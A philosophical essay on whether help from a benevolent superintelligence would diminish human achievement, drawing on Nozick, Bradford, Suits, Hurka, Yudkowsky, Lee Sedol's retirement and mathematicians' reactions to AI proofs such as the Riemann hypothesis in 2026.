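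Telling people about the help would correct these errors, though it might also affect how hard they work. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick 1974) gives the best-known argument that something could still be wrong even if the secret never came out and the false beliefs never did any harm. Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, without knowing they were there. He thinks that people would refuse to plug in for life, and that this shows that something besides experience matters to them. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines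 them to a reality that other people have made.

The researchers are much better off than someone in the tank. Their laboratory is real, they have worked hard for years, and the children recover. Their situation is closer to another of Nozick's devices, the "result machine", which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. He is most disturbed by all these machines' "living of our lives for us". Indiscriminate help partly does the same, because the guardian does the part of the work the researchers most wanted to do.

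In a 1989 version, Nozick adds that few people would wish their children a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they would never detect. He imagines an artist whose friends and critics pretend to admire the work but snicker behind the artist's back. The artist takes pleasure in the work being good, and wants more than to believe that it is. Pritchard similarly compares a life of real achievement with one that feels the same, but in which the person succeeds at work only because colleagues cover for their inadequacies. He thinks the first life is much better, and that achievements must therefore have final value. The John Templeton Foundation compares the film character Truman, whose adoring wife is an actress, with an imagined twin who really has the life that Truman only seems to have.

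The people in these comparisons lack more than achievement. Nozick's artist is held in contempt, Pritchard's second life also contains a marriage based on a lie, and Truman's wife doesn't love him. A benevolent guardian doesn't despise anyone, so a fairer comparison would be between two teams whose fifteen years felt the same, whose colleagues were equally loyal and whose cures worked equally well, but only one of which had its discovery arranged by the guardian. It still seems better to belong to the team that made its own discovery, but the difference is much smaller than in Nozick's examples.

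Comparing two lives in this way also avoids asking whether anyone would plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that most readers in several studies were averse to plugging in, but some of this reluctance may be status quo bias. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) summarises Eden Lin's version of the argument, in which two people have identical experiences but only one of them is in a machine. If the life of the person outside the machine is going better, hedonism is false, because it holds that only pleasure and pain determine how well someone's life goes for them.

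Hedonists have several answers. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* argues from the claim that nothing can benefit or harm people unless it affects their experience. If so, help that the researchers never detect would not harm them, provided it never changes how anything feels to them. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) argues that Nozick uses the word "matters" in two senses. People's refusal to plug in shows that they care about reality, but not that reality makes their lives go better, because people can want something for its own sake without its being good for them. Silverstein imagines a world where tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake, although nobody enjoys it. It would be hard to believe that smoking made their lives go well.

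He also explains why people would care about reality even if only happiness were good for them. Real friendships and real work have usually made people happy, so people have come to want them for their own sakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* presents a related answer as the hedonist's strongest. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they can't lose themselves in what they are doing. They will probably be happier if they believe their activities have value apart from pleasure, whether or not this is true. *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007), a review of a book by Roger Crisp, describes Crisp's attempt to use the evolution of values to cast doubt on whether accomplishment and authenticity have any value beyond enjoyment.

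These explanations weaken the evidence from Nozick's machine, but they don't show that real accomplishment is worthless. Evolution presumably explains why people care about pleasure too, and hedonists don't conclude that pleasure has no value. Hedonism also has implications that are hard to accept. Theunissen objects to Richard Kraut's related view that only experience counts, because it implies that the quality of your life doesn't depend on whether anyone actually reads the work you spent your best years on.

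Silverstein allows that life on the machine may lack perfectionist value, the kind Bradford finds in achievement, but still go well for the person living it. A hedonist could therefore agree that hidden help made the discovery a lesser achievement but deny that it left the researchers worse off. If the hedonist is right, a guardian that cared only about people's welfare would have no reason to let them struggle for a real achievement unless the struggle made someone happier.

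## Whether striving needs failures that cost something

A guardian could leave people's work alone and still protect them from the consequences of their failures. A climber who fell would land unhurt, and if a surgeon cut an artery by mistake, the patient would wake up well. The guardian would not have arranged anyone's success, so the objections to hidden help wouldn't apply. Yet many people would feel that the climber and the surgeon no longer had anything at stake.

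"Stakes" can mean that people may fail at what they are trying to do, that failing is bad for them, or that it harms others. A pilot who lands a full plane in fog faces all three, but they don't always occur together. A chess player in a friendly game may lose and hate losing without harming anyone else. An engineer who miscalculates the height of a flood wall for a distant town may harm thousands of people and never hear about it. A guardian could therefore remove the harm to others, or much of the harm to the person who fails, and still let people fail.

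### Games and artificial purpose

Games are the best evidence that the risk of failing is enough for striving. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In a conversation from the book, reprinted in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*, one man is going to a place called C to hear a concert and can't see why anyone should avoid B on the way. The other is racing Robinson from A to C and wants to win without passing through B.

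In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas disagree about why games are worth playing. Hurka, who wrote the first half, finds three elements in Suits's definition of a game. Players have a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand. Players accept these rules willingly because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather use the machine.

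Suits imagined a utopia that supplies everything people need, and argued that they would spend their time playing games. One of his utopians could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry, because it takes more skill. Suits concluded that playing games is the highest good. Hurka makes the weaker claim that it is good in itself. Good games are difficult, and he believes difficult activities are good as such. People who play for love of the game also value the difficulty for its own sake, and he thinks loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good.

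Hurka measures part of an activity's difficulty by how many steps have to fit together. Someone who reaches seven unrelated goals, each worth one unit, gets seven units. Now suppose the goals form a pyramid, in which four small goals are the means to two larger ones, and those two are the means to a final one. Each goal gets an extra unit for every goal below it that served as a means to it. The four small goals are still worth four units in total, but the two larger ones are worth six and the final goal seven, which makes seventeen. Someone who does everything right but misses the final goal through bad luck gets ten units.

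Success is worth more than failure in this model, but neither people's feelings about failing nor harm to others affects the score. Hurka does require a real challenge. He thinks rock, paper, scissors has little value because it is too easy, and that a game nobody could win would be no better.

Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. If so, failure matters even less, because someone who loses an absorbing game has still played it. *Games and the Good Life*, a later article, argues that both views misdescribe play.

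Bostrom relies on a similar idea for his solved world. According to Hammerton's review, Bostrom thinks an AI could design tasks that challenge people's enhanced abilities, and he calls this "artificial purpose". The rules of such a task could exclude the AI's help, just as mountaineers exclude helicopters.

### What failure costs the person who fails

It is hard to keep people from losing anything when they fail at something they care about. Suppose a climber has trained for two years for an overhanging route and has fallen off it forty times. A safety net has kept her from injury each time, but she has still spent two years on a route she cannot climb, and she minds.

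Bradford argues in *Failure* that failing can be bad in itself. She imagines a company trying to cure baldness whose drug does nothing in one case and makes every test subject horribly ill for weeks in another. Both attempts fail, but only the second harms anyone. A failure can even have a good result. In her partly fictional account, Alexander Graham Bell sets out to make a hearing aid for his wife and mother and ends up with the telephone.

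Bradford still holds that a difficult and competent attempt can be an achievement even if it misses its goal. She explains what is bad about failing by pointing out that people often aim at one thing rather than another. In her example, a runner wants to finish a marathon at least as fast as last year, rather than slower. The runner fails if she is slower, but she neither succeeds nor fails if officials cancel the race because of a tornado. Bradford compares failure to careful reasoning that ends in a false belief. Someone who reaches no conclusion merely lacks knowledge, but someone who reaches a false one ends up with the opposite of what reasoning is for. Likewise, a person who fails has brought about what they were trying to avoid.

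If Bradford is right, the climber's forty-first fall is bad for her even if she is cheerful again by dinner. A guardian couldn't prevent that harm just by improving the net. It would have to stop her from failing, change what she wants, or end the attempt, as the tornado did. If it gave the twelve researchers the formula before they had exhausted their ideas, it might spare them a failure, but they would not have succeeded either.

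How bad failure is depends on how much of an activity's value comes from the attempt. Bradford describes several possibilities, including that success is worth a great deal and unsuccessful effort very little. A harsher view is that effort has negative value when it ends in failure. She prefers to treat effort and skill as the main source of value, which success increases and failure reduces, so a failed attempt may still be worth making. None of these views implies that success is worth more when failure would have been dangerous.

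Danger might still make a climb a greater achievement, because the climber who goes up without a net has to control her fear of death, and on Bradford's account that effort counts towards achievement. But a climber who removes the net to make her climb more impressive is rather like Dunkle's scholar, who injected himself with capsaicin before writing. She could reply that climbing unprotected is a different sport, which tests composure as well as strength. This is a good reply, but it shows only that one kind of achievement needs danger. Climbers usually do their hardest routes on ropes, which let them practise moves they will probably fail.

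In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander says that Bostrom briefly suggests "utopia-free zones", where no machine will save anyone who falls, for people who think that climbing Everest doesn't count without a real risk of death. Alexander likes the idea but asks what should happen if a climber lies dying in a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. If a safe word would bring help, she was never in quite the danger she wanted, but without one a benevolent guardian has to let her die while she begs to be saved.

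Failure can also be useful. Moore (2008), in *The Difficulty of Living Well*, argues that it is one of the few things that consistently make people reflect on themselves, and that they rarely gain the same knowledge in other ways. But a climber who falls into a net can learn that her left shoulder is weak just as well as a climber who breaks her leg, and she can work on it sooner. Painful failures may be harder to ignore, which is a reason for failure to be unpleasant but no reason for it to be disastrous.

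### A doctor whose patients are safe either way

A surgeon operates on a burst appendix. If she makes a mistake, the guardian will repair it, and the patient will recover fully. She can still operate badly, and she may lose sleep and her colleagues' respect if she does. The guardian removes only the harm to the patient. Climbing would keep most of its value under these conditions, but her work seems to lose much more.

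Suits's definition helps explain the difference. The climber could take a helicopter to the top but refuses because she wants to climb. The surgeon wants her patient to get well and would gladly press a button that cured appendicitis, like the farmer who would rather have a machine. If she refused the button because she enjoyed surgery, she would be treating her patient's operation as a game.

Hurka accepts that games lack something important. People in Suits's utopia could go through all the procedures of medicine, but if a button could cure every disease, their work would lack the extra value of actually curing anyone. He thinks this value is more than instrumental. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a person who spends their life trying to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of that work, the person's life was itself better than if the city had been destroyed. So Hurka thinks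 we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. But he thinks a utopia without this good could be better overall than a world where people need doctors.

Hammerton reports that Bostrom faces a similar objection from the work of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. On Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Bostrom admits that lives in his solved world would not meet this condition, but he replies that people could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities than they have now, and asks why that wouldn't be enough. It might be enough for someone who spends the day looking at paintings, but it is less satisfying for the surgeon, who would be appreciating the guardian's care of her patients instead of caring for them herself.

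However, Metz requires people to produce value, which is different from requiring that others suffer if they fail. A woman who writes a funny poem for her brother's wedding gives the guests something good, and if nobody laughs, nobody is much worse off. The guardian could write a funnier poem, but it wouldn't come from the groom's sister. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example from Bostrom, in which a hard-working grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do. The surgeon's patient might likewise want her company even though he doesn't need her stitches. People can therefore contribute to each other's lives even if nobody is in danger, but usually through their relationships rather than their professional skill.

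The guardian could try to give the surgeon her old purpose back by falsely letting her believe that her patients would die without her. It could also make the belief true by refusing to help them, but then they would bear the risk for the sake of her sense of purpose. Alexander describes a gentler arrangement from Bostrom's book, in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and if necessary has their own brain altered so that the sadness is real. The pledge gives the climber a purpose, which is to save that person from sadness.

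Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky", perhaps because the sadness exists only to give the climber something to relieve, so both people would have been fine if neither had taken part. He thinks a sporting competition that a community cares about would be a more natural version. A World Cup player can make millions of fans happy, and they didn't become fans to give him something to do.

In *Higher Purpose*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) makes a related complaint that people who choose a cause because they feel they need one are treating the world as a supply of victims. In his view, a real purpose outside oneself begins with noticing that something is wrong and wanting to put it right. Someone with such a purpose could not want more victims, even if helping them had been the best part of their life. Yudkowsky imagines an altruist who, told that the victims may run out, replies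 that it would be better to step in front of a train than to ask for more of them just to stay occupied. He expects people would still care about their friends and about things like truth and art.

### Yudkowsky's stable rules

*Higher Purpose* belongs to Yudkowsky's series of posts on fun theory, which asks what kind of future people would enjoy living in. In *High Challenge* (2008), he imagines machines that do all the work while people play computer games. Some games are too hard, so other programs help people win. It would be simpler to make the games easier, but that would lead to a screen that shows "YOU WIN" forever. He suggests eliminating low-quality work in the future to make room for high-quality work.

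Yudkowsky distinguishes goals that are good to pursue from goals that only need to be reached. A race is worth running only if the runners have a real chance to win or lose, which they don't have if some outside intelligence has chosen the winner. Curing cancer is a goal of the second kind. If someone had worked on a cure for twenty years, and an alien superintelligence then offered them one for thirty dollars, he thinks they should "shut up and take it", because a single patient's suffering outweighs any fun they might have solving the problem. By this standard, the twelve researchers should accept the guardian's formula at once.

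*Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) proposes that people with resources to spare should use them to develop new strengths, rather than rely on more and more tools they don't understand. One reader objected that specialists working together solve problems much faster. Speed is a good reason to specialise while problems are urgent, but a weaker one after a guardian has dealt with the urgent ones.

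Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two dangers of very powerful help. It can cut the link between people's choices and what happens to them, and people who believe that help will always come may stop using their own strength. He illustrates the first danger with an AI that predicts that someone will earn $999,750. Its goal is for them to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives them $250. The person earned 99.975 per cent of the money, but if the AI had predicted that they would do no work, it would have given them the whole million.

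The table compares this policy with three others. Yudkowsky discusses the flat gift of $1,000,000, while the $400,000 earner and the $20,000 minimum are added here.

| What the AI does | Final total if the person earns nothing | If they earn $400,000 | If they earn $999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | $0 | $400,000 | $999,750 |
| Tops earnings up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
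| Gives $1,000,000 whatever they earn | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,999,750 |
| Tops earnings up to $20,000 | $20,000 | $400,000 | $999,750 |

The flat gift is four thousand times as large as the $250, but it interferes less with the person's control over the result, because every dollar they earn still adds a dollar to the total. An AI can therefore help people a great deal without making their choices pointless.

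Yudkowsky raises a problem with this conclusion. Suppose the AI gave the million because it wanted the person to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The gift and the earnings would be the same as before, but the AI would again have decided the outcome. The value of the person's work would then seem to depend on how the AI reached its decision. Yudkowsky is willing to accept this, because people sometimes care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. One of his readers suggested a test that is easier to apply, asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. The rows of the table differ in the answer to that question.

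Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better rules and no "meddling gods". He compares these rules to gravity. People know that gravity makes no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build their aeroplanes accordingly instead of praying to it. A guardian could likewise set rules that were kinder than the present world's, stable enough to rely on and simple enough to understand, and then not intervene in individual lives. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) adds that the rules should be the same for everyone.

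A guardian intelligent enough to set the rules might also foresee every life people would lead under them. If it chose the rules to produce particular lives, it would still be arranging outcomes, just in advance. To avoid this, it would have to choose the rules for general reasons, such as that bodies ought to heal well, and ignore what it knew about who would benefit. This would be hard for a benevolent guardian that could foresee a particular child's death.

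In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky says that being able to bypass a challenge makes it feel less real, even to people who refuse to do so. This is a reason against having a superintelligence stand by to help anyone who asks. Stable rules, such as the law of gravity, avoid the problem because nobody can get an exception by asking.

### A floor under catastrophe

Yudkowsky would also like the penalties for mistakes to be more proportionate. People might still get a painful blister from touching a hot stove, but they wouldn't end up in a wheelchair for life for looking away for two seconds. In *Serious Stories*, he describes a world with broken legs and even broken hearts "but no broken people". He points out that nobody designed the present world, so there is no reason to think it contains exactly the right amount of pain.

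This floor would preserve nearly everything about the climber's pursuit. Suppose the rules of nature changed so that spinal injuries healed in a month and no fall could kill. She would still have to train, and the route would still be difficult. She could still break an ankle, miss a season and never complete it. She would lose the chance to face death, and people who think a climb doesn't count without it would object.

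The surgeon would lose more, because she could no longer save a life if nobody could die or become permanently disabled. She could still make the difference between two days in bed and six painful weeks, so her patients would have some need of her. In the last row of the table, the floor likewise affects only people who earn less than $20,000, whose work adds nothing.

The height of the floor matters, because at $1,000,000 it would be the same as the policy in the second row. A kind guardian would always have a reason to raise it. Yudkowsky wonders whether children who grew up without cancer or slavery would go on to abolish the pain of a broken heart, and he can't decide whether they should. He feels drawn to a world that keeps some pain, but suspects he may only be afraid of a larger change. He also considers that a good story, and perhaps a good life, may need striving but not pain. If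 so, the guardian could raise the floor very high, as long as people could still fail.

Some catastrophes are also hard to prevent with simple rules. A rule that nerves regrow could apply automatically, as gravity does, but a rule that no parent may break a child's spirit would require something to judge what parents were doing. One of Yudkowsky's readers worried that living under rules this complicated would amount to living under an alien mind.

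A superintelligence that prevented catastrophes would certainly end a disease that kills most of the children born with it, so the twelve researchers would have nothing to cure. They could work on baldness instead, like the scientists in Bradford's example. They might well fail, and the failure would be their own, but it is hard to imagine all twelve working on the problem for fifteen years.

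## Discovery when a machine could do it better

In November 2019 Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, retired at 36. Three years earlier he had lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind. According to CNN (2019), he said that even if he became number one he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He thought a bug in the program probably explained his only win.

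AlphaGo was something like an able bystander. Lee could still compete for human titles, and his games would have been as difficult and skilful as before. Karlan argues that being the greatest player was never worth much in itself. If the universe contained only five Go players, all bad, one would be the greatest of all time, but that would hardly matter. If two superb players met repeatedly and one always won very narrowly, nearly all the value would be in the games. Karlan accepts that Lee lost something, but doesn't think the loss justified despair.

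This is a good answer to a player who only wanted to be ranked first, but Lee seems to have lost more than that. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he told the New York Times in 2024 that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of this had vanished since AI arrived. He had also stopped enjoying the game. Perhaps he had thought of a brilliant move as a discovery about Go. If so, Karlan's fighter jet, which could outrun Usain Bolt without making him a lesser sprinter, is the wrong comparison. Sprinters don't run to find out how fast things can move, but a player searching for the best move is trying to find something out, and the machine can already produce a better move.

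### Achievement gaps

Danaher and Nyholm use Lee's retirement to introduce what they call "achievement gaps", which open when automation takes away people's chances to achieve something at work. The loss is obvious when a machine takes over a whole job, but they are more interested in jobs that people share with machines, where people may supervise the machines, maintain them or carry out their instructions. They compare maintenance workers to a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but isn't the performance. An Uber driver no longer has to look for customers or plan a route, so the job demands less of the driver. Supervisors keep more of what makes work an achievement, but few people get that role, and even they may contribute little to the result. AlphaGo's designers, for example, did not work out the moves that beat Lee, and some of those moves surprised them.

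Danaher and Nyholm describe an achievement gap as the reverse of a responsibility gap, which arises when a machine does harm and nobody can rightly be blamed. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, reports that Daniel Tigard rejects the comparison because the two problems have different structures. If a driverless car kills someone, the family may rightly feel that somebody should answer for it, and find nobody who can. But when a robot assembles a car, either an engineer deserves the praise or nobody does, so there is no praise left over that some human ought to receive. Tigard still accepts that workers may miss chances to achieve things, so his reply changes how we should describe the problem but not how serious it is.

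Scripter asks how much achievement people lose overall. The weak version of the thesis is that automation removes some opportunities for achievement, and the strong version is that it leaves people with fewer opportunities on balance. The strong version needs evidence that automation closes more opportunities than it opens, and Scripter thinks Danaher and Nyholm haven't supplied it.

He describes two ways in which automation could create achievements. In "achievement spread", a diagnostic program lets doctors with less training save patients they would otherwise have lost. A few elite diagnosticians lose their advantage, but healing isn't a competition, so a rural doctor's success doesn't diminish theirs. In an "achievement swap", automation frees people for other difficult tasks. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had replaced onerous calculations with conceptual work that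 was also difficult but more enjoyable.

Scripter considers an objection about a miracle healer who cures any illness with a touch. If a company gave everyone else the same power, many more patients would recover, but curing them would no longer be an achievement for anyone. Scripter largely agrees, but he replies that diagnosis is only one of a doctor's tasks and that the others will stay difficult, at least in the near and medium term. This reply doesn't work for a superintelligence, which could do the other tasks too. His argument is encouraging for people with more limited tools, but it offers little to the twelve researchers.

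Scripter also mentions the "striving gaps" of Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, who argue that full automation would make it impossible to form a rational intention to bring about valuable results through work. Whether this is true depends on whether the machine shares what it can discover. If the guardian will never release the formula, the researchers can rationally try to find a cure, because nobody else will supply one. If it will give the formula to anyone who asks, continuing is rational only if they care about finding the cure themselves.

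*The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics* (Blog of the APA, 2025) treats worries like these as examples of one pattern, in which machines take over activities that make life meaningful. It calls for a way to tell serious losses from trivial ones. In 2026, mathematicians had to try to make that distinction for their own work.

### Mathematics in 2026

That July, just before the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Anthropic's Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*). On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. On 6 October it released hundreds of manuscripts at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), citing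 Quanta Magazine, reports 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, stated in 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution, and mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume it. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed the proof by the next day.

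The Lean community congratulated Alpöge "on this achievement", in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). He had spent months guiding Claude with expert knowledge, so he has a better claim to the result than AlphaGo's designers had to its moves. But by his own account Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and McBurnett adds in *After the heroes* (2026) that no human had read all the code. Bradford holds that competence requires true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the result. If so, Alpöge was more competent as the director of a search than as the author of an argument.

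A person who gets a proof from a single prompt is closer to Scripter's miracle healer. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which had defeated professional mathematicians for decades. This is a striking example of achievement spreading to more people if Jin's part took skill, but otherwise only solutions have spread.

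For at least a week before the October release, mathematicians also had a real able bystander in OpenAI, which was known to hold a large number of significant unpublished results. Anyone working on a famous problem had to wonder whether a company already had the answer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who champions Lean, describes this period in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), on his Xena blog. An independent committee of senior mathematicians asked the laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on their private models, to release their results "responsibly", and to support work on understanding them. Mathematicians who wish the models had never been used to find these answers may still want to see them.

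### What the mathematicians lost

Hugo Duminil-Copin won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2022. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) records that, in an interview published in December 2025, he described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. Ten months later, he said of OpenAI's October release, "They have annihilated my field of research." He had cried that night and woken his daughter.

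Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, told Thompson he felt exhilarated on some days, but also "enormous grief". To explain the grief, he recalled a letter in which Archimedes told Eratosthenes that there would be "no lack of discoverers" to add to their theorems. Strogatz felt Archimedes was writing to people like him. Thompson concludes that science is a conversation as well as a craft, and that the machines have interrupted that conversation.

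Others were grieving for their own prospects. A doctoral student told Buzzard about being stuck on a lemma, a small result needed for a larger proof, which ChatGPT then proved at the first attempt. The student wondered what the point was. A postdoctoral researcher was thinking of leaving the field. Buzzard wakes up every morning excited about the field's future, although AI has affected his own work too. A few weeks earlier he had published a post about Fermat's Last Theorem called *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it*.

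These reactions concern five goods. Priority is being the first to prove something. Usefulness is changing what other people can know or do. Understanding is seeing why a result is true, and craft is skilled work on it. Standing is the esteem that mathematicians receive for the other four. How much of each good remains depends on what the machine does with its answers.

| Good | The machine keeps its answers to itself | It publishes them | It also explains them better than people can |
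|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | A person can still publish first | Lost | Lost |
| Usefulness | Kept while the machine stays silent | Lost for finding proofs, kept for explaining them | Mostly lost |
| Understanding | Kept | Kept, but the proof may be hard to learn from | Kept, and easier to gain |
| Craft | Kept | Kept by people who still choose to practise it | Kept by people who still choose to practise it |
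| Standing | Mostly kept | May move from finders to explainers | Kept only if people admire work that machines do better |

Mathematicians in Duminil-Copin's field mainly lost the chance to be first and to be useful. Once a person or a machine has published a proof of a theorem, nobody else can be the first to discover it. The doctoral student could still have proved the lemma by hand and become a better mathematician by doing so, but no longer had a reason to want to.

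Strogatz's loss is harder to classify. Archimedes left problems that later mathematicians were needed to solve, and if a machine solves every problem as soon as someone states it, mathematicians can no longer leave their successors anything to do. But Strogatz was moved by a letter Archimedes had written more than two thousand years earlier, and people can still write to each other about what they have understood. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre described another pleasure that doesn't depend on being needed. McBurnett reports that, on his hundredth birthday, Serre preferred to talk about the pleasure of "watching mathematics move forward" rather than that of discovery.

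The standing people gain from a discovery depends partly on scarcity. McBurnett recounts an analogy by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch in which a city uses gold as money until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once gold is plentiful, people have little reason to fight over it, and eventually it can't serve as money. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to stop competing for ownership of theorems and to give more recognition to exposition, teaching and judgement. But if machines made good explanations as plentiful as theorems, explanations would earn less recognition too.

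### Understanding as the aim of discovery

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a lecture to the July congress published as an essay, Tao asks what mathematicians want when they solve problems. They want solutions, but many solutions are wrong, so they also want to verify them. They then want to communicate the verified proof and have other mathematicians digest and accept it. Finally, they want to work the result into the theory that students learn, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable.

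For a long time, whoever solved a hard problem usually also understood the solution, trained students in the new technique and gave others something to build on, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. Machines can now solve problems without providing these other benefits. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs. He says authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

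Buzzard reports that people on social media have called this moving the goalposts. He thinks the charge is unfair, because experts have known for decades that prize-winning proofs bring new understanding as well as a theorem. William Thurston made the same point about the purpose of mathematics in a 1994 essay, long before machines threatened mathematicians' jobs. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became dominant because it was the only check on intuition that worked on a large scale, not because it was what made mathematics valuable. But Buzzard suspects that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that their biggest prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. They probably valued both hard proofs and new understanding, and had no need to say which mattered more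 while the same people supplied both.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Tao and treat understanding as part of the idea of proof. They argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. A reader can in principle work through such a proof alone and be convinced of the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. A formal proof can make a theorem certain without being intelligible to anyone, and they think mathematicians need a new ideal of proof that includes human insight.

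This is unconvincing as a claim about whether Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Several checking programs confirmed every step, and most published proofs have not been checked that thoroughly. Mathematicians also already take much on trust. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says that the complete proof of his results on the stability of black holes takes up well over two thousand pages of technical papers, and few readers will check them all.

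The argument is much stronger as an account of what proofs are for. Soon after the announcement, Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". His blog post includes a smaller example from the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. An elliptic curve of rank 29, a record when it was found, came with a geometric explanation. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came only with equations, and Scholze said nobody had really learned anything from them. Klainerman compares Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of a certain kind can solve equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

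*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises a related puzzle. If nobody in a community has read a proof, it is unclear in what sense the community knows the result. Its members can rely on the result and use it in other proofs, but they don't know it yet if knowing it also means being able to say why it is true.

### If machines also explained better

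Suppose a superintelligence proved the Riemann hypothesis in forty pages that any good graduate student could follow, and that made it obvious why the hypothesis is true. The proof would meet every requirement De Toffoli and Duede set, so it would not be an empty triumph, even though no human would have discovered anything. They argue that proofs must give people understanding, but not that people must produce the proofs. Their argument therefore gives everyone a reason to learn mathematics, but no reason to leave the discoveries to humans.

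Progress towards such explanations was already quick in November 2026. McBurnett lists what happened within days of Alpöge's announcement. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, about 1/58 of its original length. Michael Rubinstein published a 265-page exposition that Claude, Codex and Gemini had written under his direction, then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola and Claude wrote a readable 73-page account, in which they state which steps they took on trust. People directed all of this work, and McBurnett hopes that they will have an important role as teachers and explainers, though people could once have hoped the same about finding proofs.

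People may not be able to fall back on checking other people's arguments either. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

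Tao believes that a proof can be too well written. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. As a young man he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, covering one page with frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought. An AI that smooths out these difficulties could produce a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. This is a good criticism of polished text, but a machine that explained better would identify where readers needed to struggle. It might even withhold the answer until they had tried to find it, as a good teacher does, so that students would again make discoveries, though only as exercises.

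Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, ask whether people would have to move the goalposts again if AI could convincingly explain and defend its creative processes. Klainerman regards the invention of new concepts as the creative core of mathematics and doubts that AI can take it over. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose insightful definitions and conjectures as well as proofs. Klainerman thinks it irresponsible to predict this so confidently. Even if Klainerman is right about AI in 2026, a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at inventing concepts too.

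A machine that proves a theorem first can deprive a mathematician of priority and usefulness, but it can't understand the theorem for her. In Bostrom's solved world, a machine might put the understanding directly into her brain, making years of study unnecessary, but she would still be the one who had it. If understanding is valuable for its own sake, it keeps that value when machines make human research redundant, and they may make much more of it available. People who mainly wanted to know why the primes behave as they do should welcome this, though it is less consoling for those who wanted to make the discovery themselves.

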